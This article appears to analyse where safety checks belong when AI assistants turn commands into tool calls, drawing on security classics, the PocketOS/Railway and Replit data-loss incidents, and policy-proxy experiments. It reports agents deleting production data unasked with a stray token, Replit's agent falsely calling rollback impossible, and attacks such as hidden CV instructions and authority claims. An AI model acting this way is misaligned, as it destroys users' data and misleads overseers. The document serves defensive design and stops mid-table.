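# Server-side enforcement and client-side trust when an AI assistant passes human commands to tools

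## Who checks what between a person's command and a tool's action

Server-side enforcement means putting a safety check in the program that carries out an action, or just in front of it, where the program requesting the action cannot alter the check. Banks, web shops and operating systems have worked this way for decades. AI assistants make the placement of checks an issue again, because an assistant with tools turns what a person types into commands for file stores, mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and often also tells those systems that the person agreed. Sometimes the assistant has misread the person, or the person never agreed to anything. Which safeguards still work in those cases depends mostly on where the check runs and what information it uses.

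Four parties take part. The person gives a command. The model, an AI system, reads the conversation and proposes tool calls, which are requests that name a tool and its arguments. The client is the application that runs the model, shows things to the person and sends the calls to the tool server. The server carries them out on files, accounts, databases or devices. Many clients and servers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in whose documents "host" means the whole client application.

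### Following one command

A person types "clear out old drafts". The assistant asks a file store to delete a folder named Drafts, which holds 400 files, and adds the argument "confirmed: true".

| Step | What the receiving party has | What it cannot check by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Person to client | The typed words and a logged-in session | Whether the account holder is the one typing |
| Client to model | One long text: the client's instructions, the conversation, tool descriptions, any documents fetched along the way | Which parts of that text the person wrote or would endorse |
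| Model to client | A proposed call: delete folder Drafts, confirmed: true | Whether the call matches what the person meant (the client can ask) |
| Client to tool server | The tool's name, its arguments and an access token | Whether the person requested this, saw it or agreed to it |
| Result back to person | The model's account of what happened | Whether that account is right (the person can open the folder) |

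The server has the least information about what the person asked for, and MCP's designers intended that. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. The history stays with the client application, which also handles consent. This protects privacy, since a weather service has no need to read someone's mail. But it also means a file store cannot compare the request "clear out old drafts" with the command "delete the folder Drafts" to detect the mismatch. Sending the transcript to the server would not solve this, because the server would have to trust the client to supply it accurately.

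Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a plain call as containing the tool's name, its arguments and some metadata about the protocol version and the client software. A "confirmed" argument exists only if the tool's designer added one. Unless the client's code fills it in, the model writes it, just as it writes other arguments such as a folder's name.

### Identity, permission and agreement

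People often confuse authentication, authorisation and consent. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as granting a principal (roughly, a user or a program acting for one) access to certain information. Consent is narrower than either and means that a particular person agrees to a particular action at the time of the request. In the example, the access token can be genuine and its scope, the set of actions it permits, can include deleting folders, but neither fact shows whether the person wanted to delete 400 files.

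A claim is not authenticated just because a model has examined it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a pattern in which a user claims to be the model's developer and the model correctly answers that it cannot verify this. The user then asks the model to devise a test. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, marks the answers and returns "Verified". The only new evidence is text from the same dialogue. The paper advises that applications should never convert such free-form judgements into authenticated state or permission to use tools. A model's finding that "the user agreed" is the same kind of judgement about a conversation, even when a server receives it as "confirmed: true".

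### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set the standard for a reliable check. It dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances, some of whom wrote and ran their own programs. Existing defences kept outsiders out but did little to stop a malicious user with legitimate access. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a grid with users and programs as rows, objects as columns, and the permitted operations in each cell.

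Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that checks access. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can defeat it. It must run on every access, because a program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works. The study then compared GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the supervisor program that handled input and output for users mostly ran with that confinement suspended. The supervisor itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it.

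A rule written into a model's instructions does badly on all three requirements. Other text can change how the model behaves, the model can propose a call without applying the rule, and no one can exhaustively test a large neural network. A confirmation dialog in the client is small enough to test, but another client or a direct call to the server bypasses it. A check in the tool server can meet all three requirements, provided there is no other way to reach the same files.

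Anderson noted that the concept still presupposes authenticated users, physical security and protected communications. It also doesn't account for consent, because the grid records what a user may do but not what the user wants at a given moment.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic text on that gap, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

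The operating system's check was correct, but the compiler held authority from both its operators and its user, and it could not specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names in its own directory, but the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The engineers added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as unforgeable tickets. Each capability both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A user who cannot write to the billing file therefore has no ticket for it to give the compiler.

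An assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the person's access token, but the name of the folder to delete may come from the person, from the model's guess or from a document the model has just read, and an ordinary name does not indicate which. Handles are identifiers that a server issues so that later calls can refer to the same basket or transaction. The Model Context Protocol's guidance makes Hardy's point about them, stating that with an authenticated server, a handle is a name and not a capability, and that the server should check the caller's authority on every call.

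Prompt injection exploits this position with text in a document, web page or tool result that the model follows as if the user had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs and is given a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. Database software solved a similar problem by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but a language model has one channel and predicts the next token from everything in it. Training the model and marking outside text as data make the attack harder, but David C thinks it may never go away entirely and calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker might be able to do anything the model's tools can do, and should constrain those tools with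 ordinary deterministic code.

### The server's decision as a function

The function D(q, s, c) gives the server's decision, which is either "allow" or "refuse". The request q contains the tool's name, its arguments, and the accompanying token. The state s is the server's own information about the files, their owners, its rules, the time, and the number of deletions so far today. The claim c is 1 if the client reports that the user agreed and 0 otherwise. The client chooses q and c, but it can affect s only through calls that the server allows.

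A rule is a consent-independent limit if

D(q, s, 0) = D(q, s, 1) for every q and s.

A false c then changes no decision, whether it came from a bug, a model's error or an attacker. Let A(s) be the set of requests the rules allow in state s, and h(q, s) the harm done by request q in that state. A single call can do no more harm than the largest h(q, s) among the requests in A(s). This limit gives no protection if A(s) includes "delete everything". The state changes after each call, so the limit for a session is the largest total harm from any sequence of allowed calls. Rules that check each call in isolation can allow a lot of total harm unless s includes a running count.

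Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, prove a bound of this sort for a proxy between an assistant and its tools. They treat the model as untrusted and do not try to tell an attack from an honest mistake. Whatever runs lies in

T(C) ∩ T(Π),

where T(C) is the set of exchanges that the credential permits and T(Π) the set that the policy permits. An extra restriction on an action the policy already permits cannot widen the result. The proof needs every relevant call to pass through the proxy, which is Anderson's second requirement again, and it needs the platform to attach the assistant's identity outside the arguments that the model writes. If the policy's owner has written down the wrong policy, the proxy enforces the wrong policy.

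Supabase, a database hosting company, offers a limit of this kind in its MCP server. In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a database user without write permission and disables the other tools that change things, and a report of consent does not re-enable them. The setting restricts the model's tool calls, but it is part of the server address in the client's configuration, so a program that can edit that configuration can remove it.

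Reported consent is a c that the server acts on but cannot check. Let A(s, 1) be what the server allows with the claim of consent and A(s, 0) what it allows without it. A client that always sends 1 gets all of A(s, 1), just as it would from a server with no consent rule, so the check is only as strong as the client. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers the general mistake of relying on the client to protect the server. In one of its examples, a client logs a user in and sends a change of address only if the login succeeded. The server never connects the two steps, so an attacker with a modified client can skip the login. MITRE's remedy is to repeat on the server every check that the client makes. This doesn't work for consent, because a server can check whether a date is valid or a password is correct, but not whether somebody said yes. With an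 assistant, the consent field can be wrong even if nobody has modified the client, because the model may be filling it in.

Reported consent is in everyday use. To create a project through Supabase's server, a client must first call a tool named confirm_cost. According to the tool's description, as reproduced in PolicyLayer's *confirm_cost*, the model should have the user confirm the cost. The call returns an identifier to include in the creation request, which proves at most that the client called the tool. A community-built server for the same databases first rejects a high-risk operation and issues an identifier, according to Glama's directory listing *confirm_destructive_operation*. The confirmation then runs exactly the operation that was rejected. This is effect binding, which means the approval covers only one action with one set of arguments. But the server still relies on the model's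 report that the user approved and has no independent evidence of it.

Verified consent supplies that sign. The server receives evidence e in place of c, and allows a request only if q is in A(s) and a test V(q, e) succeeds. The test might check a signature made with a key that is stored on the person's phone and unavailable to the client. A signature made for q fails the test for any other request. Because q must also be in A(s), approval cannot override the server's own limits. Millstone and colleagues impose the same condition in their design, where an approver can release a held call but cannot rewrite it or reverse the data owner's refusal. They also require a channel that the assistant can neither read nor forge, a deadline, and protection against using one approval twice.

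With such evidence, the server has to trust the person's device and whatever displays the action there, rather than the client, about consent. A button inside a session that the assistant also controls does not provide this evidence. Hossen (2026) found in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that a browser assistant can give the approval itself, while a service-side check against what the user had named in the task beforehand rejected all 70 attack runs.

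In all three designs the client still chooses q. A server can refuse a request or hold it for approval, but it cannot turn the wrong request into the one the person intended. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an assistant to a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and is correct only if those instructions preserve the program's meaning. Checks on tool calls apply to the output of that translation. If a misleading document leads the model to misjudge which drafts are old, the resulting call can be well formed and within scope but still wrong. None of the eleven defence systems that Qu and colleagues reviewed covered the whole path from intent to execution.

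### The 400 files under each design

Suppose 60 of the 400 files are drafts more than a year old, the ones the person meant to delete. Another 250 are recent drafts, and 90 are signed contracts that someone misfiled. Deleting the folder would destroy 340 files the person wanted to keep.

A server can enforce limits that apply whether or not the person has consented, such as allowing at most 50 deletions a day through an assistant and keeping every deleted file recoverable for 30 days. This server refuses to delete the folder, even if the request includes "confirmed: true". The model may then delete files one by one. The 50 it can remove on the first day could all be the wrong ones, but it needs eight days to empty the folder, and the person has 30 days from the first deletion before any file is permanently lost. The limits also slow down people who know what they want. Removing just the 60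 old drafts takes two days, and someone who wants the whole folder gone must wait or use the file store's own website.

A server that relies on reported consent deletes all 400 files in one call. How often this happens depends on the client. For example, if 1,000 requests to delete a folder are mistaken, and the client's own code sets the confirmation field only after the person presses a button, the server receives confirmations only for the requests the person approved. If the model sets the field, and does so without asking in 3 per cent of cases, 30 folders are deleted. If injected text makes the model do this every time, all 1,000 are deleted. The server's code is the same in all three cases, and its operator cannot tell from a single request which kind of client sent it.

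With verified consent, the server holds the request to permanently delete the folder Drafts and its 400 files, and sends these details to the person's phone for approval. Someone who expected a few dozen files may well pause if they read the number. If they refuse, the server deletes nothing. An approval covers only that request, so the client cannot use it on another folder, such as Contracts.

The designer decides how much the signature covers. If it covers only the command "delete Drafts", and 12 files are added to the 400 in the folder after the person approves, the signature still matches and the server deletes all 412. Signing a list of the files, or a version number for the folder, prevents this. The wording on the screen matters as much. If the client writes the message, the phone can show "delete 60 old drafts" while signing a request to delete 400, and the server then has a valid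 signature on a request the person never saw. The server has to generate the description from the request it will execute, and the phone has to show it unchanged.

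## Railway and PocketOS: a safeguard in the dashboard that the API lacked

A server can keep deleted data recoverable for a while without checking whether anyone agreed to the deletion. Railway, which hosts websites and databases, had this safeguard, but only for deletions made through its web dashboard. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted a customer's production data through Railway's API, the interface for programs, which lacked the safeguard.

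The customer was PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. It kept its database on a Railway volume, a disk that keeps its contents when the program using it restarts. Its developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. There are two main accounts of the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours afterward, when the data still seemed lost. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* a few days later, after the recovery.

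### From a staging task to a lost database

On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an API token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent one request, volumeDelete, with the volume's identifier. That volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

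Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The backups had disappeared from view with the volume, so PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

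Railway needed two days to recover the data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery. Computing also reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without saying whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS's customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

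### Where the two accounts differ

Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups inside the volume, so that one deletion destroys both. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded to the backups' entries in Railway's system, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups", whether or not a customer has set up their own. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used for the recovery, but its success shows that usable data still existed.

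No customer could have planned on that, though. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two volumes attached at the same place used the same API call to remove one, and deleted the one that held the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Nothing in the post suggests that an AI agent was involved. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, and that the documentation included a warning. The reply did not mention offsite copies.

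Abdelwahab also describes the API call as a "legacy endpoint" that let the agent skip Railway's safeguards, which makes the call sound more obscure than it was. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists it among its ordinary examples, and version 5.6.1 of Railway's command-line program sends the same request.

### A delay that the caller could leave out

Railway introduced the 48-hour grace period for volumes in August 2025 (*Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). Abdelwahab's earlier post *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes the mechanism in some detail. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, the server checks that they have access to the environment. For a destructive change it also requires an administrator, who must enter a second login factor if the account has one. The server then schedules the deletion for 48 hours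 later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels within that time, the server restores the volume; otherwise it destroys the data.

All of this runs on Railway's server, where a client cannot alter it, but it did not always run. In the code that Abdelwahab published, the delay is optional. If the caller doesn't request it, or if the user or the record of the change is missing, the function deletes the volume at once. The delay should have been the default, with immediate deletion as an exception that needs a reason. The API call may not have gone through this function, but Railway confirmed in a reply to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the call lacked the dashboard's grace period. This violates Anderson's second requirement, that a check must run on every access.

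Railway then applied the delay to API deletions too, as it announced on 1 May in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also postponed deleting the backups, so they stay available as long as the volume does.

Railway now delays deletion through both the dashboard and the API, so a volume still exists for 48 hours after a deletion request, whatever the agent believes or reports about the user's agreement.

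With the delay, Railway still accepts the request, but the harm h(q, s) falls from permanent loss to an interruption if somebody cancels the deletion within 48 hours. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so PocketOS would easily have met this deadline. Its service would still have gone down, but only until someone used the restoration link.

### Why typing "DELETE" would not have helped

Crane's first demand was for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name doesn't meet that requirement, because a model can fill in the volume's name or the word "DELETE" like any other argument, as with "confirmed: true" in the drafts folder example. It helps with people because it interrupts a habit and makes them read what they are about to delete.

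Before deleting a volume, Railway's command-line program asks whether the user is sure, and asks for a second login factor if the account has one. It then sends a deletion request that contains only the volume's identifier, so the user's "yes" is not sent to the server. A documented option lets scripts skip the question, since nobody is there to answer it. PocketOS's agent did not use this program, so it was never asked to confirm the deletion.

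Some of Railway's other safeguards have the same limitation. A week before the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) announced an MCP server whose tool for deploying changes is labeled "destructive", so that the client asks the user first. Railway has also blocked AI agents from running the command in its command-line program that deletes files from a volume. Both safeguards can prevent accidents when the agent uses those tools. Abdelwahab argues that the MCP server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But that set restricts only calls made through the MCP server, and an agent that finds an API token on the disk can still call the API directly, as happened here.

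A text message or an email is different, because the answer travels through a channel that the agent doesn't control, unless it can read the mailbox. If a deletion needs approval by email, the data stay until someone answers, whereas Railway emails a restoration link and permanently deletes the data if nobody uses it within 48 hours. However, an agent with access to the mailbox could approve a deletion itself, while the worst it could do with Railway's email is hide it, since the link only restores data.

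Not everyone thinks an API should require confirmation. The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, notes that most cloud providers don't require it, because they assume that anyone with the right credentials means what they request. It recommends narrowly scoped tokens, stored securely. The assumption fails when an agent uses a token that someone created for another job, but a delay before permanent deletion doesn't depend on that assumption. According to Akamai's *Delete a volume*, deletion through the API cannot be undone, while the storage system described in NetApp's *Protection against accidental volume deletion* keeps a deleted volume recoverable for at least 12 hours by default.

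### Four kinds of token, and none for domains alone

Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively "root", with unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the screen for creating them did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* lists four types of token.

| Token | What it reaches | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
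|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user may do, in every workspace | No. The agent found one of these |
| Workspace | Every project in one workspace | Only if production was in another workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project | A staging token would have; a production token would not |
| OAuth (granted by the user to an application) | The workspaces or projects the user selects, at a chosen level of access | Yes, if the user left out production or allowed only viewing |

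Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access, because the token belongs to the workspace, not to a person, and restrictions on individual members don't apply to it.

A project token for staging would have stopped the agent. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and a company's public domains normally point to its production system. A project token for production could change those domains and also delete the production volume, as The Daily WTF found after trying the token screen. Crane said that tokens could not be limited by environment or by operation, but only the second claim was true. A token that permitted only domain changes would have blocked the deletion whichever environment the volume was in.

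OAuth permissions are also defined mostly by workspace or project and by role. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* offers viewer, member and admin access to workspaces, and viewer and member access to projects. Scopes in MCP raise the same question of how finely to divide permissions. Another advantage of OAuth is that access tokens expire after one hour, according to Railway's instructions for agents, so one left in a file would soon be useless. Abdelwahab promised a clearer screen for creating tokens but did not promise tokens limited to single operations.

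The delete request also contained too little information for the server to detect a mistake. In the command-line program's code, a request to attach or detach a volume includes both the volume and the environment, while a request to delete one includes only the volume. If deletion also required the environment, an agent working on staging would presumably have written "staging", and the server could have refused because the volume belonged to production. This check might well catch an honest mistake, but it would not stop an attacker, who could write "production".

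### Testing the fix

The delay protects the volume, but a database can lose all its data while its volume stays intact. In May 2026 a customer posting as docrocket-mad reported, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, that a command inside the database had deleted a business's bookings, customer records and financial data. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of rescue, but was told on Railway's forum that those safeguards cover the deletion of infrastructure, and that the database had correctly carried out a valid command. Wiping a volume also destroys its data without deleting the volume. muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, had accidentally replaced a volume and learned that a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours, but not a wiped one. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes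 all its backups.

Other safeguards cover some of these routes. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous log of changes and can rebuild the database as it stood at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. Customers have to switch it on in advance. If the whole project or volume is gone, the guide's only remedy is a copy the customer has stored elsewhere, preferably somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access to.

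Some actions leave nothing to restore. A server can hold an email for a few minutes before sending it but cannot take it back from the recipient, and no grace period helps after an agent has published a password. People also need some deletions to be final, such as the removal of personal data that a company should never have collected.

The delay causes problems for automated jobs that relied on deletion taking effect at once. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer posting as Anonymous describes deleting a service and trying to install it again. The old volume still counted towards the storage limit, and the customer could not force its deletion. Railway's support bot told alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, that even staff could not shorten the window. This is annoying, but it also makes the safeguard strong, because if the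 API had an option to delete immediately, an agent could set it.

Misleading replies from the server caused more avoidable trouble. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon described a volume that stayed on the list even though the API had returned "true" and the command-line program had printed "deleted". The customer concluded that the deletion had failed and tried five ways to delete the volume, including attaching it to new services and deleting those. An agent could easily do the same, and might try a method that isn't subject to the 48-hour deletion delay. A message saying that the volume was queued for deletion and would remain for 48 hours, as meirelon suggested, would have prevented the repeated attempts.

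Finally, somebody has to notice the deletion and use the emailed link to cancel it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a team tried to reconnect a deleted volume by hand, which does not work during the grace period, and lost its development data. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 got a production volume reconnected and the website back online, but the volume was still due to be destroyed on 12 August unless someone used the link. PocketOS noticed its deletion at once because its whole service had failed. A rarely opened archive deleted on Friday afternoon would be permanently lost on Sunday afternoon, before anyone was back at work.

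### Rules in the prompt, and Replit's code freeze

PocketOS also had written safety rules, some from Cursor and some of its own. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested, then listed the principles it had violated. Crane presents this as a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a model produces a plausible answer from the text in front of it, which here included the rules and an accusing question, so the answer is not evidence of why the deletion happened. That objection seems right. The quoted rule also covers only commands to git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and not a request to delete a disk through a hosting company's API.

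Better-worded instructions might have made the deletion less likely, and experiments with policy proxies have measured how much effect such instructions have. But the token would still have worked for an agent that ignored them. Crane similarly wants enforcement in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions. Cursor can also ask for approval before it runs a command, though Crane does not say whether PocketOS used this feature.

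A similar failure had occurred nine months earlier at Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. The agent could still write to the production database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Someone who believed the agent would have given up on data that Replit could restore. This is a good reason for a server to notify users directly when an action can be undone, as Railway does by email.

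Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit also began work on a planning and chat-only mode, in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. With separate databases, a mistaken command during development damages a test copy, whatever the agent has read or ignored. However, the credentials must be separate too. PocketOS already had separate staging and production environments, and the agent crossed from one to the other using a single account-wide token.

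## Telling the model the rules versus blocking the call: experiments with policy proxies

The incidents at PocketOS and Replit don't show how often written instructions fail, or whether better ones would have worked. Several experiments in 2026 compared instructions in the prompt with a policy proxy, a program between the client and the tool server that passes on only the calls its rules allow.

### One list of tools, in the prompt or in the proxy

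In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) ran the simplest comparison, using a registry of 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool had a tag for its area, such as payments, identity or analytics, and each agent had a role that permitted one area. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pushed the agent towards a tool outside its area. Fifty asked for the forbidden operation directly, and fifty implied it. Another fifty claimed special authority, as when a chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to issue a refund. The last fifty began with a harmless request.

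The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5, all much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. In the first condition, they received the tools of both areas, between 71 and 182 per task, with no guidance. In the second, their instructions also listed every permitted tool and prohibited all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The unauthorised invocation rate is the share of the 200 tasks in which the model selected a tool from the forbidden area.

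| Model | No guidance | Rules in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The instructions helped every model, but by very different amounts. Claims of authority worked best against Haiku, which selected a forbidden tool in 96% of the tasks that used them when it had no instructions, and in 22% when it did. Such claims cannot affect the proxy, because it reads the agent's role from a signed token and ignores the conversation. The proxy's rule therefore applies whether or not the user consents.

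Any model would have scored 0% with the proxy, because the proxy removes tools by the same tags that Uppala's measure uses to identify forbidden ones. The zeros show that the software applied the rule, but not whether the rule was right. A payments agent that refunded the wrong customer would also score 0%, because refunds are in its area.

The rates for instructions are measured, and they depend on the test. Uppala forced the models to call a tool every time, so they could not decline. In a further test they could decline, and 100 of the requests were impossible with the permitted tools. With the rules only in the prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku's 11.5% may therefore be largely due to the forced choice. Behind the proxy, Llama still called a tool in 71% of the impossible cases. Those calls were permitted but could not have done what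 the user asked.

Later results on instructions are mixed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of assigned tasks. Every combination of model and agent software did so at least sometimes, and more reasoning did not consistently help. By contrast, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that in 384 reruns with explicit authorisation rules, no agent proposed an action outside them. This result favours instructions, but zero in 384 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 130, which an organisation running thousands of tasks a day would notice.

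The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to answer a request for the tool list, and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Uppala measured this on a single machine without network delays. A model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so even a much slower proxy would add little to the total wait.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

When the client requests the list of tools, Uppala's proxy returns only those the agent's role permits. When the client calls a tool, the proxy checks the role again before passing the call on.

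The second check is necessary because hiding a tool does not disable it. A model can guess the name of a hidden tool or copy it from an injected document. Another program can call the tool without requesting the list, and a client may still have a list from before an administrator withdrew a permission. Millstone and colleagues make the same point about their proxy. Although a deployment's security depends on this second check, the experiment's 0% comes from the first, because the experiment recorded which tools the models selected.

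The first check mainly saves effort. Uppala estimates that listing the permitted tools in the prompt would take about 25,000 tokens per request for a registry of 500 tools. A shorter tool list can also help or hurt a model's performance on permitted tasks. On 140 such tasks, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the rules in the prompt to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls that the models attempted, so Qwen's decline came from its choices among the tools it could see.

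Neither check applies to calls that bypass the proxy, such as the PocketOS agent's direct call to Railway's API. Millstone and colleagues keep the server's credential behind the proxy, where the agent cannot read it. Uppala assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the role tokens or tampered with the registry, and the design does not cover an agent that delegates to another with wider permissions.

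### Rules about records and fields

Permission for a whole tool is often too broad. An assistant allowed to read an issue tracker can read every issue its credential gives it access to, including one with a password pasted into the description. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda, who released a simplified version of its production system, therefore check both the call to the server and the response.

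Their rules can narrow a search, cap the number of records, remove or mask fields, refuse a change, or hold a call until someone decides whether to allow it. In one example, an assistant can list only issues that belong to its user's team, at most 100 at a time, and receives only approved fields. If it tries to update a critical issue, the proxy holds the call for the engineer on duty, who has one hour to decide. The released version can hold a call but cannot yet resume it, so the evaluation did not test approvals.

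Such rules need a connector, code that translates each tool's calls and responses into actions, records and fields. No rule can remove a field that the connector doesn't translate. Connectors are harder to write when MCP tools don't declare the structure of their output, and most don't. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers did.

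The evaluation used imitations of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, a system for managing IT work. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) attempted 71 tasks with no data-handling rules, with six such rules in the prompt, or with both those rules and the proxy.

| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
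| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The requested task was done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The prompt made the models less likely to repeat secrets, but it barely changed what they read. By the time a model withholds a secret, the secret is already in its context, where it can influence the next call. The tasks fall into 35 scenarios of unequal size. With each scenario weighted equally, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

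The design guarantees some of this, because no model receives a field in a response if the proxy has removed it from that response. But models can still infer hidden values. In the remaining failures, models reconstructed a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the number of records matching each search revealed part of a masked field. Masking secrets in free text also works only when the patterns match them, so its perfect score in this test is an empirical result rather than a guarantee.

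The guarantee also depends on the connector and the server behind it. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the imitation server mishandled searches that combined the assistant's filter with the proxy's, and in 65 of those it searched more widely than it should have. Excluding these trials changes the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points, but in a real deployment this kind of fault could expose records that the policy excludes.

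The share of completed tasks fell by 18 percentage points. Twelve of the 71 tasks could not succeed because they asked for something that the policy refuses or holds, which accounts for at most 17 points of the drop. The rest must come from tasks that the policy allowed in some form. Most of these needed the proxy to remove or change something first, and the models completed 71.7% of those. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which Millstone and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate how often such a proxy would obstruct ordinary work. Protected data had also leaked in many of the tasks completed in the other conditions. The share of trials that the main grading model rated both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

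### A fixed rule or a second model

A rule has to exist before the call, and people make more kinds of requests than any list of rules can cover. Another model could instead judge whether each action fits the request, but the timing of that judgment matters a great deal. Millstone and colleagues also tested a model that reviewed the assistant's messages, and 58.6% of those trials still had a failure, because the review came after the assistant had read the data and made the changes.

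*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) puts the judgement before the action and compares this approach with a system that mostly uses fixed rules. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model turns the user's request into permissions that specify the tool, the allowed values or sources of sensitive arguments, and the number of uses. Ordinary code then checks each call against these permissions. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, a call that sends $100 to another account fails, even though the tool and the amount are right. Uppala's proxy would let that call through. If no permission covers a call, an isolated model judges whether the user's request requires the call and can add a permission.

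Li and colleagues tested variants of the system with Llama 3.3 70B against attacks that planted instructions in tool results and the agent's memory.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
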